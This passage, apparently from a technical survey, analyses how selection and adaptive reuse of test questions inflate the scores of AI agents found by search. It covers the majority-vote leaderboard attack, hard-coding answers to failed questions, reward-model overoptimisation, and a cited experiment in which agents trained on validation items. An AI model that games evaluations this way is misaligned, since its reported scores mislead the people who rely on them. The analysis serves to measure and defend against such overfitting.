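Many searches do not report a lead over the average candidate. They report how far a new design beats the incumbent on the same questions. Hu and Tang write the measured gain of candidate i as its true gain plus c + ηᵢ. Here c includes the incumbent's own luck with its sign reversed: if the incumbent was unlucky on these questions, every new candidate seems to improve on it. Their formula for the average overstatement of the best candidate's gain is

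(1 − h_w²) σ_w κ_m + E[c],

where σ_w² = s² + e_η² and h_w² = s²/σ_w². On fresh questions E[c] is zero, which leaves the lucky part of the lead over the average candidate. They also prove that the split holds for the lead over the candidates' own average score, so nobody has to know μ.

A candidate's gain over the incumbent is noisier than the candidate's own score. If all scores in the running example have independent errors, the difference between a candidate and the incumbent has a standard error of √2 × 12.4, or 17.5 points, and half of its variance comes from the incumbent. The incumbent's error makes a single reported gain less certain, but it adds the same amount to every candidate's gain and so cannot help one beat another. The formula for the lucky part should therefore use 12.4, which gives a predicted overstatement of 23.4 points, rather than 17.5, which gives 34.4.

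When Hu and Tang estimated s from pilot runs for their pre-registered study, they subtracted the whole candidate–incumbent variance from the spread of the candidates' measured gains. They later noted that this removes too much noise, but kept the values only because the completed experiments had used them.

To separate the two sources of noise, Hu and Tang compare results question by question. Let v be the variance across questions of the difference between a candidate's result and the incumbent's, and let v_cc be half the variance of the difference between two candidates' results. With n questions, the noise specific to each candidate has variance e_η² = v_cc/n, and the shared noise has variance (v − v_cc)/n. If the incumbent behaves like one more candidate, v_cc/v is 0.5. Hu and Tang measured ratios between 0.44 and 0.60 in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. They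 conclude that the candidates resemble one another more than they resemble the incumbent, but by their own definitions this is true only for ratios below 0.5. It is safer to conclude that roughly half of the noise in a measured gain came from the incumbent.

If an earlier round chose the incumbent for its high score on the same questions, the incumbent's luck is positive on average and E[c] can be negative. In that case, the formula for fresh questions no longer gives the overstatement.

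### Why acceptance adds more bias

A search of this kind usually keeps its best new candidate only if the measured gain is positive. This rule introduces bias even if there is just one candidate. In Hu and Tang's example, a change lowers true performance by exactly e, the standard error of its measured gain. Without a filter, its measured gain is right on average. To pass the filter, its error must exceed +e, which happens 16% of the time. The errors that do exceed it average

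e × φ(1)/(1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53e.

The accepted change therefore appears to help by 0.53e on average when it actually harms by e, an error of 1.53e. The average error after acceptance is 0.80e for a change with no true effect and 0.29e for one that helps by e. Harmful changes need the most luck to be accepted, so the bias is worst when most proposals are harmful, as they were after the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's experiments.

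When labels are weak, an ordinary change can look much better than it is. A rewrite that lowers accuracy by 5 points, measured with a standard error of 17.5 points, would pass the filter 39% of the time. When it passed, the search would record an average gain of more than 12 points.

The number of competing candidates affects how much the acceptance filter adds to the bias from picking the best one. The best of 30 weakly scored candidates almost always beats an incumbent of average quality on fresh questions, so the filter changes little. When a search tests only one to four candidates at a time, the filter can add more bias than picking the best does.

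### Competing definitions of the winner's curse

Different papers use "winner's curse" for different quantities. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, sort them out for randomised experiments, such as tests of several versions of a website. Their selective winner's curse is the same as inflation, and their regret is the same as the shortfall. They add the global winner's curse, which is the winner's score minus the true value of the best option available. The three satisfy an identity in every single experiment:

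selective − global = regret.

Suppose two agents have true accuracies of 55% and 45%, and their scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 12.4 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 17.5 points, so the worse agent wins with probability Φ(−10/17.5), or 28%. Berman and colleagues' formula for average regret multiplies this probability by the 10-point gap. The table compares the results with those for the 30 candidates with s = 5 points and independent errors, where the best candidate's true accuracy averages 55.2%.

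| Definition | Two agents | 30 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Selective: score minus winner's true accuracy | 5.9 points | 23.4 points |
| Global: score minus best agent's true accuracy | 3.1 points | 17.0 points |
| Regret: best agent's true accuracy minus winner's | 2.8 points | 6.4 points |

The selective figure is the relevant one for someone about to deploy the winner, because it predicts how far performance will fall below the winning score. The global figure measures how far the top score overstates what the best candidate could do. The two differ by the regret, so the global figure looks more reassuring precisely when the search has picked the wrong agent. de la Pena and colleagues prove that differences in true quality can only lower the global figure compared with equally good candidates. Such differences can only lower the selective figure too, because the winner's error is never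 larger than the largest error.

Confusing the two definitions may explain the wrong figures Smith and Winkler later corrected. They define expected disappointment as the winner's score minus the winner's own value, but the wrong figures are what a simulation would produce if it subtracted the best option's value instead. For options one standard error apart, the winner's score averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1.00, which gives the mistaken 0.22. For options two standard errors apart, the score averages 2.05 and the best option is worth 2.00, which gives the mistaken 0.05. The correction mentions only an error in the simulation model.

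## When does the highest score pick the wrong agent?

A winner's score can be far too high even when the winner is the best bet. Suppose the candidates exist before the test, nothing except their scores distinguishes them, and the errors in those scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error e. Then a candidate with a higher score also has a higher expected true accuracy. The formula for the real part of the winner's lead shows this for normally distributed accuracies, but it is true for any distribution. At a score of x, expected true accuracy rises with the score at the rate

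Var(A | X = x)/e²,

where the numerator is the variance of true accuracy among candidates with that score. A variance cannot be negative, so a higher score is never a worse bet. Hu and Tang prove a similar result for one round of a search in which all the candidates share the incumbent's luck. The winner may still not be the best candidate, but no other way of choosing by the scores does better on average.

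More candidates also help, but slowly. In the running example, with weak labels and s = 5 points, the highest-scoring of 4 candidates has an average true gain of 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the highest-scoring of 30.

### Some scores are noisier than others

If some candidates' scores are noisier, those candidates reach the top too often. Complementary labels cause this by themselves. The variance of the score is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, and its slope with respect to A is

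(3 − K − 2A)/n.

With three or more answer options, this is negative for any accuracy above zero, so weaker agents always get noisier scores. But when an answer key is used, the variance of the scores is A(1 − A)/n, which is largest at 50% accuracy, so among agents below 50%, weaker ones get less noisy scores.

If two agents with true accuracies of 90% and 75% are scored on 88 four-option questions with complementary labels, their scores have standard errors of 5.7 and 8.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the weaker agent scores higher 7.7% of the time. This would fall to 3.2% if its score were only as noisy as the better agent's. The problem grows when weak candidates outnumber good ones. With 29 agents at 75% and one at 90%, the highest score among the 29 averages 91%, and the search picks the best agent only about 45% of the time.

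Scores also differ in how noisy they are when a search tests some candidates on fewer questions. Suppose one candidate avoids the rejected option on 20 of 22 questions and another on 76 of 88. Their scores are 73% and 59%. But if candidates average 45% with a spread of 5 points, their expected true accuracies are 46.1% and 47.0%, so the candidate with the lower score is probably the better one. The scores can be compared fairly only after each is shrunk by its own factor. Arbuzov lists the same effect among known patterns in rankings, where small units tend to fill both the top and the bottom places.

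Unequal noise can make stricter selection harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all the others get exact scores. Every candidate's score is unbiased. Yet candidates that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, while those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre candidates with lucky scores. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually climbs back towards 1, not to zero as the paper states, because the noisy candidates with values near 1 need the least luck to pass. About 16% of all candidates still have a true value above 1.

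### When most new candidates are worse

A search that improves an incumbent step by step can get steadily worse if its proposals are mostly harmful. Hu and Tang prove this for an extreme case in which every new candidate lowers true performance by the same amount d (so s = 0) and the search draws fresh questions in every round. The search accepts the highest-scoring candidate whenever it outscores the incumbent, so every acceptance is a mistake caused by luck. If the chance of an acceptance is p, true performance falls by pd per round on average, even though every accepted change shows a positive measured gain.

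The table applies this to the running example, with independent errors and changes that each lower accuracy by 5 points.

| New candidates per round | Chance of acceptance, weak labels | Average loss per round | Chance of acceptance, answer key | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.9 points | 25% | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 69% | 3.5 points | 52% | 2.6 points |
| 30 | 93% | 4.7 points | 84% | 4.2 points |

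When there is no real improvement to find, adding candidates does harm because each one is another chance for a high score by luck. More questions per round reduce the loss.

If candidates differ, some changes are worth accepting, but the threshold should be above zero. For a single proposal whose true effect has mean μ and standard deviation s, Hu and Tang show that the best rule for one round is to accept only measured gains above −μe²/s², where e is the standard error of the gain. Accepting every positive measured gain is therefore best only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms. With μ = −5 and s = 5 points, the threshold is about 61 points with weak labels and 11 points with an answer key.

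In practice, most proposals can be harmful. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the incumbent, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points depending on the setting.

The downward drift has less support. Hu and Tang saw a loss on Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' queries, in exploratory runs with three repetitions. In the pre-registered study, eight searches that used 16 questions ended an average of 0.6 points below where they started, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four of the eight lost accuracy. Their scores on the selection set still rose by 12.5 points. These searches reused the same questions in every round, so they did not test the theorem directly. Reusing questions lets an incumbent keep its lucky score, which makes it harder to replace. The theorem also assumes that proposals stay equally harmful as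 the incumbent gets worse, which is unlikely to last, since a bad agent should be easier to improve.

### Bias in the overseer

So far, every score has been right on average. If the overseer systematically scores some candidates too high, the search tends to select them, and asking more questions makes this mistake more consistent.

The estimate from complementary labels relies on specialists being chosen at random. Suppose that specialists instead choose which option to reject, and that they reject the most plausible wrong option only one time in six instead of one in three. An agent whose wrong answers are always this option gets half a point, on average, for each of them. If its true accuracy is 45%, its score averages 72.5%. An agent with 55% accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly across the wrong options still averages 55%.

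The worse agent wins 88% of the time with 88 questions and 99% of the time with 352. If specialists rejected every wrong option equally often, the worse agent would win only 28% of the time with 88 questions. Yin and colleagues leave biased and uncertain experts to future work, and point to existing methods for biased and noisy complementary labels.

AI judges can share biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Arbuzov notes that showing a judge two answers in both orders cancels a preference for the first position but not one for length. As in the leaderboard example, adding judges helps little if they share the bias. When the correlation between their biases is 0.9, twelve judges reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent judges would, although their random noise falls to 29% of a single judge's. The panel's scores therefore look precise but are almost as biased as one judge's.

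The earlier split of the winner's lead can also include the overseer's bias. Suppose this bias varies between candidates with standard deviation b, independently of quality and luck. The variance of the scores is then s² + b² + e², and quality, bias and luck contribute to the winner's lead in proportion to these three terms. With s = b = 5 points and weak labels, the highest-scoring of 30 candidates leads by 29.1 points on average, of which 3.6 come from quality, 3.6 from bias and 21.9 from luck.

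If the same overseer scores the winner on fresh questions, the expected lead falls to 7.2 points because luck no longer contributes, but half of that lead is still bias. Even unlimited questions in the original search would raise the real share of the lead to only one half. A held-out set therefore gives a fair estimate of the winner's true accuracy only if its labels are free of the bias that influenced the choice.

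### Refugee matching and sample splitting

Research on refugee placement shows how an estimate can stay biased even after what looks like an independent test. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and other researchers proposed an algorithm that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location and assigns people to maximise predicted employment. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have done elsewhere, so researchers often estimate the gain from the same predictions. Because the algorithm selects placements with high predictions, it also selects predictions that are too high, which inflates the estimated gain.

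Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method on simulated refugees. They trained prediction models on 33,000 people, then assigned another 1,000 to 43 locations with limited places. In the simulation, a person's chance of work depended on their background and on the location, but no background suited one location better than another, so all assignments that filled every place had the same expected employment rate. The models still predicted gains of around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% reported in earlier studies of real refugees.

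The usual remedy is sample splitting, or choosing with one part of the data and evaluating with another. This stops luck in the choice from inflating the evaluation, but if the evaluation relies on a second prediction model, that model can make the same systematic mistakes as the first. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example. A treatment's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, reaches 100 at 98% of the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted through the origin matches the data well, with a typical error of about 8. However, its highest prediction is at the maximum dose, where it predicts a benefit of 99 and the real benefit is zero. A second line fitted to independent data gives the same prediction, and no amount of data can fix the error because a straight line can't represent the drop.

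A model with the correct functional form can fail too. In another of their examples, almost all past refugees went to one location, and whether they found work depended only on a personal trait. The data barely show whether the trait matters everywhere or only in that location. Ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks estimates to stabilize them, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model therefore predicts a nonexistent benefit from matching people to locations. With enough past data, its predictions become accurate and stable for people placed as before, so they pass the usual checks. Models trained on separate samples also predict the same false benefit.

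In the simulation, Bastani and colleagues re-evaluated each assignment with models trained on random resamples of the original training data. The false gain persisted in full for one type of model, shrank but stayed large for a second, and mostly disappeared for a third. Because the simulation's samples were not fully independent, the evidence against independent sample splitting comes from the theoretical examples.

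Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, replied with an analysis of real placements. One of their estimates measures the gain without using predictions. It counts only refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. On the 2018 data, the estimated gain in employment was 14.2 percentage points, compared with 13.2 from the original method. On a newer dataset, it was 4.3 points, compared with 8.4. The 95% confidence intervals of both weighted estimates included zero, although most of the other estimates were statistically significant.

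The two papers are compatible. Bastani and colleagues show that the method can report large gains where none exist, but they state that this does not prove the real assignments ineffective. The reply suggests that the 2018 gains were probably real, but the intervals are too wide to show how large. For agent search, the comparable mistake would be to train a second AI judge on separate data and treat its agreement with the first as proof that the winner is good. Correct answers to fresh questions would be much better evidence.

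### When extreme scores come from extreme errors

Very large errors can be common enough to explain almost all the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues work out when this happens. A candidate's score is its true value V plus an error X, and they consider only candidates that score at least t. They prove that the average true value of these candidates tends to the average of all candidates as t grows, if:

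- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, so that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is;
- extreme true values are much rarer than extreme errors, in the sense that tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, an extremely high score gives no information about quality, because it most likely comes from a single huge error. The tails of normally distributed errors fall so fast that a very high score is more likely to combine good luck with high quality. If V also has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit as t rises.

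An accuracy score cannot exceed 100%, so these limits do not apply to it literally, but rare large errors can have the same effect. Suppose 1% of candidates, regardless of quality, exploit a bug in the scoring code and always score 100%. In the running example, with s = 5 points and weak labels, the winner's average true gain would be roughly:

| Candidates | No bug | 1% exploit a bug |
|---|---|---|
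| 10 | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |
| 30 | 3.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 300 | 5.4 points | 0.3 points |

With 300 candidates, at least one almost certainly exploits the bug, so the winner is no better than a randomly chosen agent. Testing the winner on new questions would not reveal this if they were scored with the same code.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the chance of an error above t falls like exp(−t^θ), the largest error among m candidates grows at most like (ln m)^(1/θ). Normal errors have θ = 2, so this bound grows like the square root of ln m, and going from 30 to 1,000 candidates raises it by about 40%. With θ = ½, the same increase in candidates would roughly quadruple the bound.

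If scoring errors depend on quality, the selected candidates can be worse than average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where candidates with larger errors tend to have lower true value, so stricter selection keeps reducing quality. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this "strong" Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It uses "weak" for cases where selection becomes useless and "benign" for cases where it still helps.

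### Experiments with reward models

The best-known experiments on this problem involve reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimised responses to score higher on one of these imitations, the fixed model's score for the responses first rose and then levelled off or fell.

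Heavy-tailed errors may not be the reason, because Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were broadly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They suggest instead that errors and quality were dependent in the 2023 experiments, since responses that exploit a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, responses have normally distributed true quality with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of N comparisons between pairs of responses. The average true gain is at most

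σ√(2 min{D, ln(1 + 2pN)}),

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. D measures how far optimisation moves the responses away from the language model's usual ones, and is at most ln m for picking the best of m. Once D exceeds the logarithm on the right, further search cannot raise this limit without more data. Extra data also help slowly. If p = 1 and N = 1,000, doubling the limit set by the data would take about 8 trillion comparisons.

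Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it works as an optimisation target. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer directly, using another learned model as the standard of writing quality. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests but usually led to worse results when a language model was trained on their scores. Partly trained reward models sometimes led to better results than fully trained ones. Such training optimises more intensely than picking from 30 existing agents, so the reversal may be weaker in agent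 search.

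## How much worse can it get when the search reuses the same test items?

The formulas for the winner's luck assumed that the candidates existed before anyone drew the questions. This is usually false after the first round of a search, because the designer model has received the earlier scores and, as Hu and Tang note, most systems test its new candidates on the same questions. This adaptive reuse can inflate scores far more than picking the best of 30 fixed candidates does. The extra inflation depends on what the feedback reveals about the selection set.

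### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. With an answer key, the chance that an agent's score on n questions misses its true accuracy by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). The chance that at least one of m scores misses by that much is at most the sum of the m separate chances, 2m exp(−2nt²). This second step is the union bound, and it works however the candidates' errors are correlated. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the same inequality in their study of competition leaderboards. Setting the total chance to 5% gives a margin that covers all m scores at once, including the winner's:

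t = √(ln(40m)/(2n)).

For m candidates and n questions, the margin is of order √((log m)/n). With 30 candidates and 88 questions, it is 20 percentage points. With complementary labels, rescaling multiplies the margin by K − 1, as in the bound Yin and colleagues prove for a single agent. In the running example, this makes the margin 60 points, compared with 43 for one agent chosen in advance. If the winner scores 72%, its true accuracy is guaranteed only to be at least 12%, which is worse than blind guessing. The normal approximation would give a margin of about 39 points, which is not much more useful. Reducing the guaranteed margin to 10 points would take about 3,200 complementary labels, or 350 ordinary ones.

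Going from 30 to 1,000 candidates raises the margin only from 60 to 74 points. If the search adaptively reuses the same test items, however, extra candidates can raise the margin by much more.

### The majority-vote attack

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a candidate written with knowledge of earlier scores on the same questions, because the candidate then depends on those questions. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an extreme example with two measurements. If the first returns a number with unlimited precision, its last digits could encode the whole data set. The analyst can then choose a second measurement that gives a perfect result on those data and nowhere else. A score on 88 questions has only 89 possible values, so one score can't carry that much information, but many scores together can.

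Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to exploit reused test items. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and the search has no information about the answer key.

1. Submit k agents that guess at random.
2. Keep the ones that score above 50%.
3. Submit a new agent that answers each question by a majority vote of the agents kept.

A random guesser's score has a standard error of 1/(2√n), and the guessers that land above 50% exceed it by about 0.4/√n on average. On any question in the selection set, a kept guesser is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. This advantage is tiny, but voting amplifies it. With about k/2 voters, the number of right votes exceeds half by 0.2k/√n on average, while its standard deviation is only √(k/8). Dividing one by the other shows that the vote is right on a share of about

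Φ(0.56√(k/n))

of the questions, or roughly 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n) when k is small compared with n. On new questions, the guesses have nothing to do with the right answers, so the vote's true accuracy is still 50%.

Smith puts the vote's score at 55% after n/10 guessers and 67% after n. The approximation above gives slightly higher scores, 57% and 71%. The next table shows the approximation's results for 88 yes-or-no questions.

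| Random guessers | Best guesser's score | Vote's score | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 61% | 63% | 50% |
| 88 | 63% | 71% | 50% |
| 300 | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 97% | 50% |

With 30 guessers, the attack barely beats picking the best guesser. The gap widens as the number of guessers, k, increases, because the vote's lead grows like √k while the best guesser's lead grows like √(log k). A single adaptive step is enough for the attack, since only the last agent depends on any earlier score.

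Complementary labels do not prevent the attack. On a test with four options per item, the attack keeps the guessers that score above average and takes their most common answer. With 30 guessers, this vote scores about 51%, about the same as the best guesser. With 300, the vote scores about 85% and the best guesser about 63%, although both have a true accuracy of 25%. The vote reflects only which options to avoid, but avoiding them is enough to raise the score.

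Blum and Hardt prove that the vote gains an amount of order √(k/n) with probability at least 2/3 if the reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, so publishing fewer decimals gives little protection. They also simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The public score became strongly biased, while the vote did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. The attack doesn't require seeing the questions or knowing which labels count toward the public score.

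A designer model could do something similar by accident, because combining the best earlier agents into an ensemble is an ordinary design idea. A search that picks the members by their scores and then tests the ensemble on the same questions follows the same three steps. Real agents are not random guessers, so the ensemble may also be better than its members, in which case its score would mix the real gain with the false one.

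More answer options make the attack harder. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, study a search that starts with no information about which of K options is right. They prove that the number of scores the search needs to reach a given false gain grows at least in proportion to K, as long as that number is below about n/K for a test of n items. But only the options that are still plausible count. If an agent can dismiss two of four options, the question is as easy to exploit as a yes-or-no question.

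Feldman and colleagues also tried their attacks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories. They started from the outputs of a model with about 75% accuracy. The attacks worked best when limited to the model's top few predictions for each image, and the best one raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points after 5,000 scores.

### Counting what the search could have learned

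The union bound can still work if it counts every agent that the search could have produced, not just those it did. Suppose everything the designer learned about the selection set fits into b bits. Then the search could have produced at most 2^b different final agents. If the designer's random choices do not depend on the selection set, this list of possible agents is fixed before anyone draws the questions. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each agent on the list, so the margin formula holds with 2^b in place of m. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced this description-length argument for adaptive analysis, which makes no assumption about how clever or malicious the designer is.

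Counting treats every possible history as equally important, although some may be very unlikely. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, have a finer measure. They prove that the average inflation is at most

σ√(2I/n),

where σ measures the noise from one question (at most 0.5 with an answer key, or 1.5 with complementary labels and four options). I is the mutual information between the candidates' scores and the identity of the winner. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the luck in the scores.

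If somebody chose the winner in advance, I is zero and there is no inflation. If 30 candidates are equally good and have independent errors, each is equally likely to win, I is ln 30, and the formula gives the earlier √(2 ln m) ceiling. If one design is good enough to win 90% of searches and the other 29 share the rest equally, I falls from 3.4 to 0.66 and the ceiling falls by more than half. However, I depends on how the winner would change with other sets of questions, which a single search does not show.

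In an adaptive search, each yes-or-no reply adds at most ln 2 to I, so with an answer key, the average inflation after k replies is at most 0.59√(k/n). The majority-vote attack uses only one such reply per guesser (whether it scored above 50%) and gains about 0.23√(k/n). No search that receives the same number of yes-or-no replies can gain three times as much on average.

### Why stable scores generalise

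Another approach lets the designer see as many scores as before but adds noise to them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), showed that differential privacy, a standard developed to protect people's personal data, also protects against adaptive overfitting. A scoring program is differentially private if replacing any one question barely changes the probability of anything it might report. Formally, for any two selection sets x and x′ that differ in one question, and any set R of possible reports,

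Pr[report in R, given x] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[report in R, given x′] + δ,

where ε and δ are small.

This helps because the designer knows the selection set only through the program's reports, so replacing one question with a fresh one barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular agent. The removed question is then new to the search, but the final agent must still do nearly as well on it, so fitting that question cannot have added much to the agent's score. The same is true of every question in the set. If δ is zero, the agent's average accuracy on the selection set is at most exp(ε) times its average true accuracy. With ε = 0.1 and a true accuracy of 45%, the average inflation is at most 4.7 points, not counting the noise that the program added to the report.

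Privacy has two properties that make it suitable for a long search. First, anything a designer computes from private reports is also private, so the guarantee holds however the designer uses them. Second, the guarantee weakens slowly as reports accumulate. If k reports each satisfy the definition with ε, together they satisfy it with about ε√k. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, points out that other notions of stability no longer hold when results are combined this way and one result influences the next choice.

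These facts suggest how much noise to add. Replacing one question changes an accuracy score by at most 1/n. If the noise has standard deviation s, each report has an ε of about 1/(ns), and k reports together have about √k/(ns). The total error is roughly the noise plus the remaining inflation, s + √k/(ns), which is smallest when

s = k^(1/4)/√n.

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, about √k/α² test questions are enough to keep k adaptive scores within α of the truth if noise is added to the scores. Without added noise, about k/α² questions are needed. Adding noise therefore makes the number of scores that n questions can safely support grow like n² instead of n.

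For small selection sets, the remedy adds too much noise. With 30 scores and 88 questions, the formula gives noise of about 25 points with an answer key, nearly five times the score's standard error, and 75 points with complementary labels. In the experiments in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. That standard deviation is under 5 points for 4,000 questions but 32 points for 88.

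Dividing the questions among the 30 candidates would also avoid reuse, but each candidate would get only about three. Dwork and colleagues describe another method whose error depends mainly on the number of adaptive rounds r, growing like √(r(log k)/n). A search that writes its 30 candidates in three batches, and uses the scores only between batches, has three rounds instead of 30. The method does not require the boundaries between rounds to be specified.

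### Limits on any scoring method

Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient scoring program can stay accurate for every search that asks for about n³ adaptive scores. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this to about n², roughly the number that private scoring can handle. They conclude that an efficient program that must withstand every search may as well be differentially private.

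In both proofs, an analyst works out which items the program holds. Hardt and Ullman's analyst identifies them one at a time, using about n² scores for each. The method comes from fingerprinting codes, which publishers can use to trace a pirated copy back to its buyer. Encryption denies the program useful information about items outside its sample. Once the analyst knows almost all the items, the analyst asks for a statistic whose value on those items is very different from its value in general.

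The theorems rely on several conditions:

- The program must run in a feasible amount of time.
- One-way functions must exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes them.
- The data must be complex enough that the number of possible items grows faster than any fixed power of n.
- The analyst knows the distribution from which the items come.

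If the data are even more complex, with on the order of n² yes-or-no attributes per item, Steinke and Ullman need neither the limit on computing time nor the cryptographic assumption. For simpler data, slow methods can answer exponentially many adaptive queries, but their running time grows with the number of possible items, which would be enormous for questions written in ordinary language.

Theorists have also studied how many items very precise answers require. When Smith wrote his survey, k adaptive answers accurate to within α were known to require at least about √k/α items, while the best methods needed about √k/α². *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) reports narrowing this gap to a factor of log(1/α).

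For 88 questions, n² is 7,744, far more than the 30 scores in the running example. But the theorems give only orders of magnitude, so 7,744 is not a safe limit. They do show that every scoring method needs some limit on the number of scores.

### One bit, a score or the failed questions

How much a designer model can learn from each test depends on the feedback the search returns. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply the description-length argument to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The same argument gives the following margins for the running example, each with 95% confidence. In the one-bit rows, the search returns only whether each candidate is the best so far.

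| What the designer learns from each test | Agents that could win | Margin, answer key | Margin, complementary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 20 points | 60 points |
| One bit, stopping after 5 new bests | 27,841 | 28 points | 84 points |
| One bit, no limit on new bests | 2²⁹, or 537 million | 37 points | over 100 points |
| The exact score | more than 10⁵⁶ | 87 points | over 100 points |
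| The failed questions | no useful limit | none | none |

The limit on new bests helps because it makes most replies "no", and a long run of identical replies carries little information. Thirty equally good candidates would produce about four new bests on average. The Ladder, a leaderboard method by Blum and Hardt, relies on the same effect.

There are more possible sequences of 29 exact scores than possible answer keys for 88 four-option questions, so counting alone cannot rule out that the search has worked out most of the key.

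A simple method is enough to produce the last row. A designer that sees the failed questions with their correct answers can write those answers into the next agent's code. With complementary labels, it needs only the list of failures, because failing a question means choosing the rejected option. A typical candidate in the running example fails about 16 of the 88 questions. If the next version gives any other answer to those 16 questions and leaves the rest unchanged, it avoids every rejected option and scores 100%, while its true accuracy on new questions is still 45%. This can happen after a single test, so a search such as ADIAS, which keeps a list of unrepaired failures, should take that list from questions outside the selection set.

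Limiting the length of the winning agent gives a similar guarantee regardless of what the designer saw, as long as the agent has no other access to the selection set. For agents described in at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000, Bertran and colleagues' formula for short prompts would require about 19,000 questions with an answer key to get a margin of 10 points. They note that the formula is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally plausible, although most are gibberish.

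All these margins and rates are worst-case bounds, not forecasts. A margin of 87 points means only that the argument cannot rule out an error that large. The bounds cover a designer that uses all its feedback to fit the selection set, but most designers try to write better agents, and public leaderboards have overfitted much less than the √(k/n) rate would allow. The error can also exceed the bounds if information leaks by another route, for instance if the designer model saw the selection questions during its training.

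Bertran and colleagues compared the three kinds of feedback in practice. Their agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, trained models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items. Agents that received exact scores showed no visible overfitting. Agents that received one bit per test did at least as well on held-out data in all eight tasks, so the extra information in an exact score seems to have helped little.

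The guaranteed margin at the seventh new best is 4.7 points when the one-bit method is used with 5,000 validation items, 50 tests and at most seven new bests. With 88 items instead of 5,000, it would be 35 points.

In a third experiment, the agents could read the validation items. Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs, and for several tasks also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels to encourage memorising. Of the 102 successive best models, 38 did more than 10% better, in relative terms, on the validation set than on held-out data. Many of the agents had trained on the validation items. The experiment shows that current agents can find and use this shortcut when they have the access and the incentive, but it does not show how much access alone would do, because access, instructions and data all changed at once.

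## Can a held-out set be reused without losing its value?

A held-out set stops being held-out once a designer model uses a score from it to write the next agent. Using fresh questions for every test would prevent this, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the number of labels then grows in proportion to the number of tests. Several researchers have instead designed scoring programs that give the search very little information about the held-out set with each answer. These programs can work well with thousands of items, but 88 weak labels are far too few for them.

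### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues call their program Thresholdout. It uses a training set, which the search may use freely, and a held-out set, which the search can reach only through the program. In agent design, the selection set would play the part of the training set. The organiser fixes a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B in advance. For each candidate, the program then does the following:

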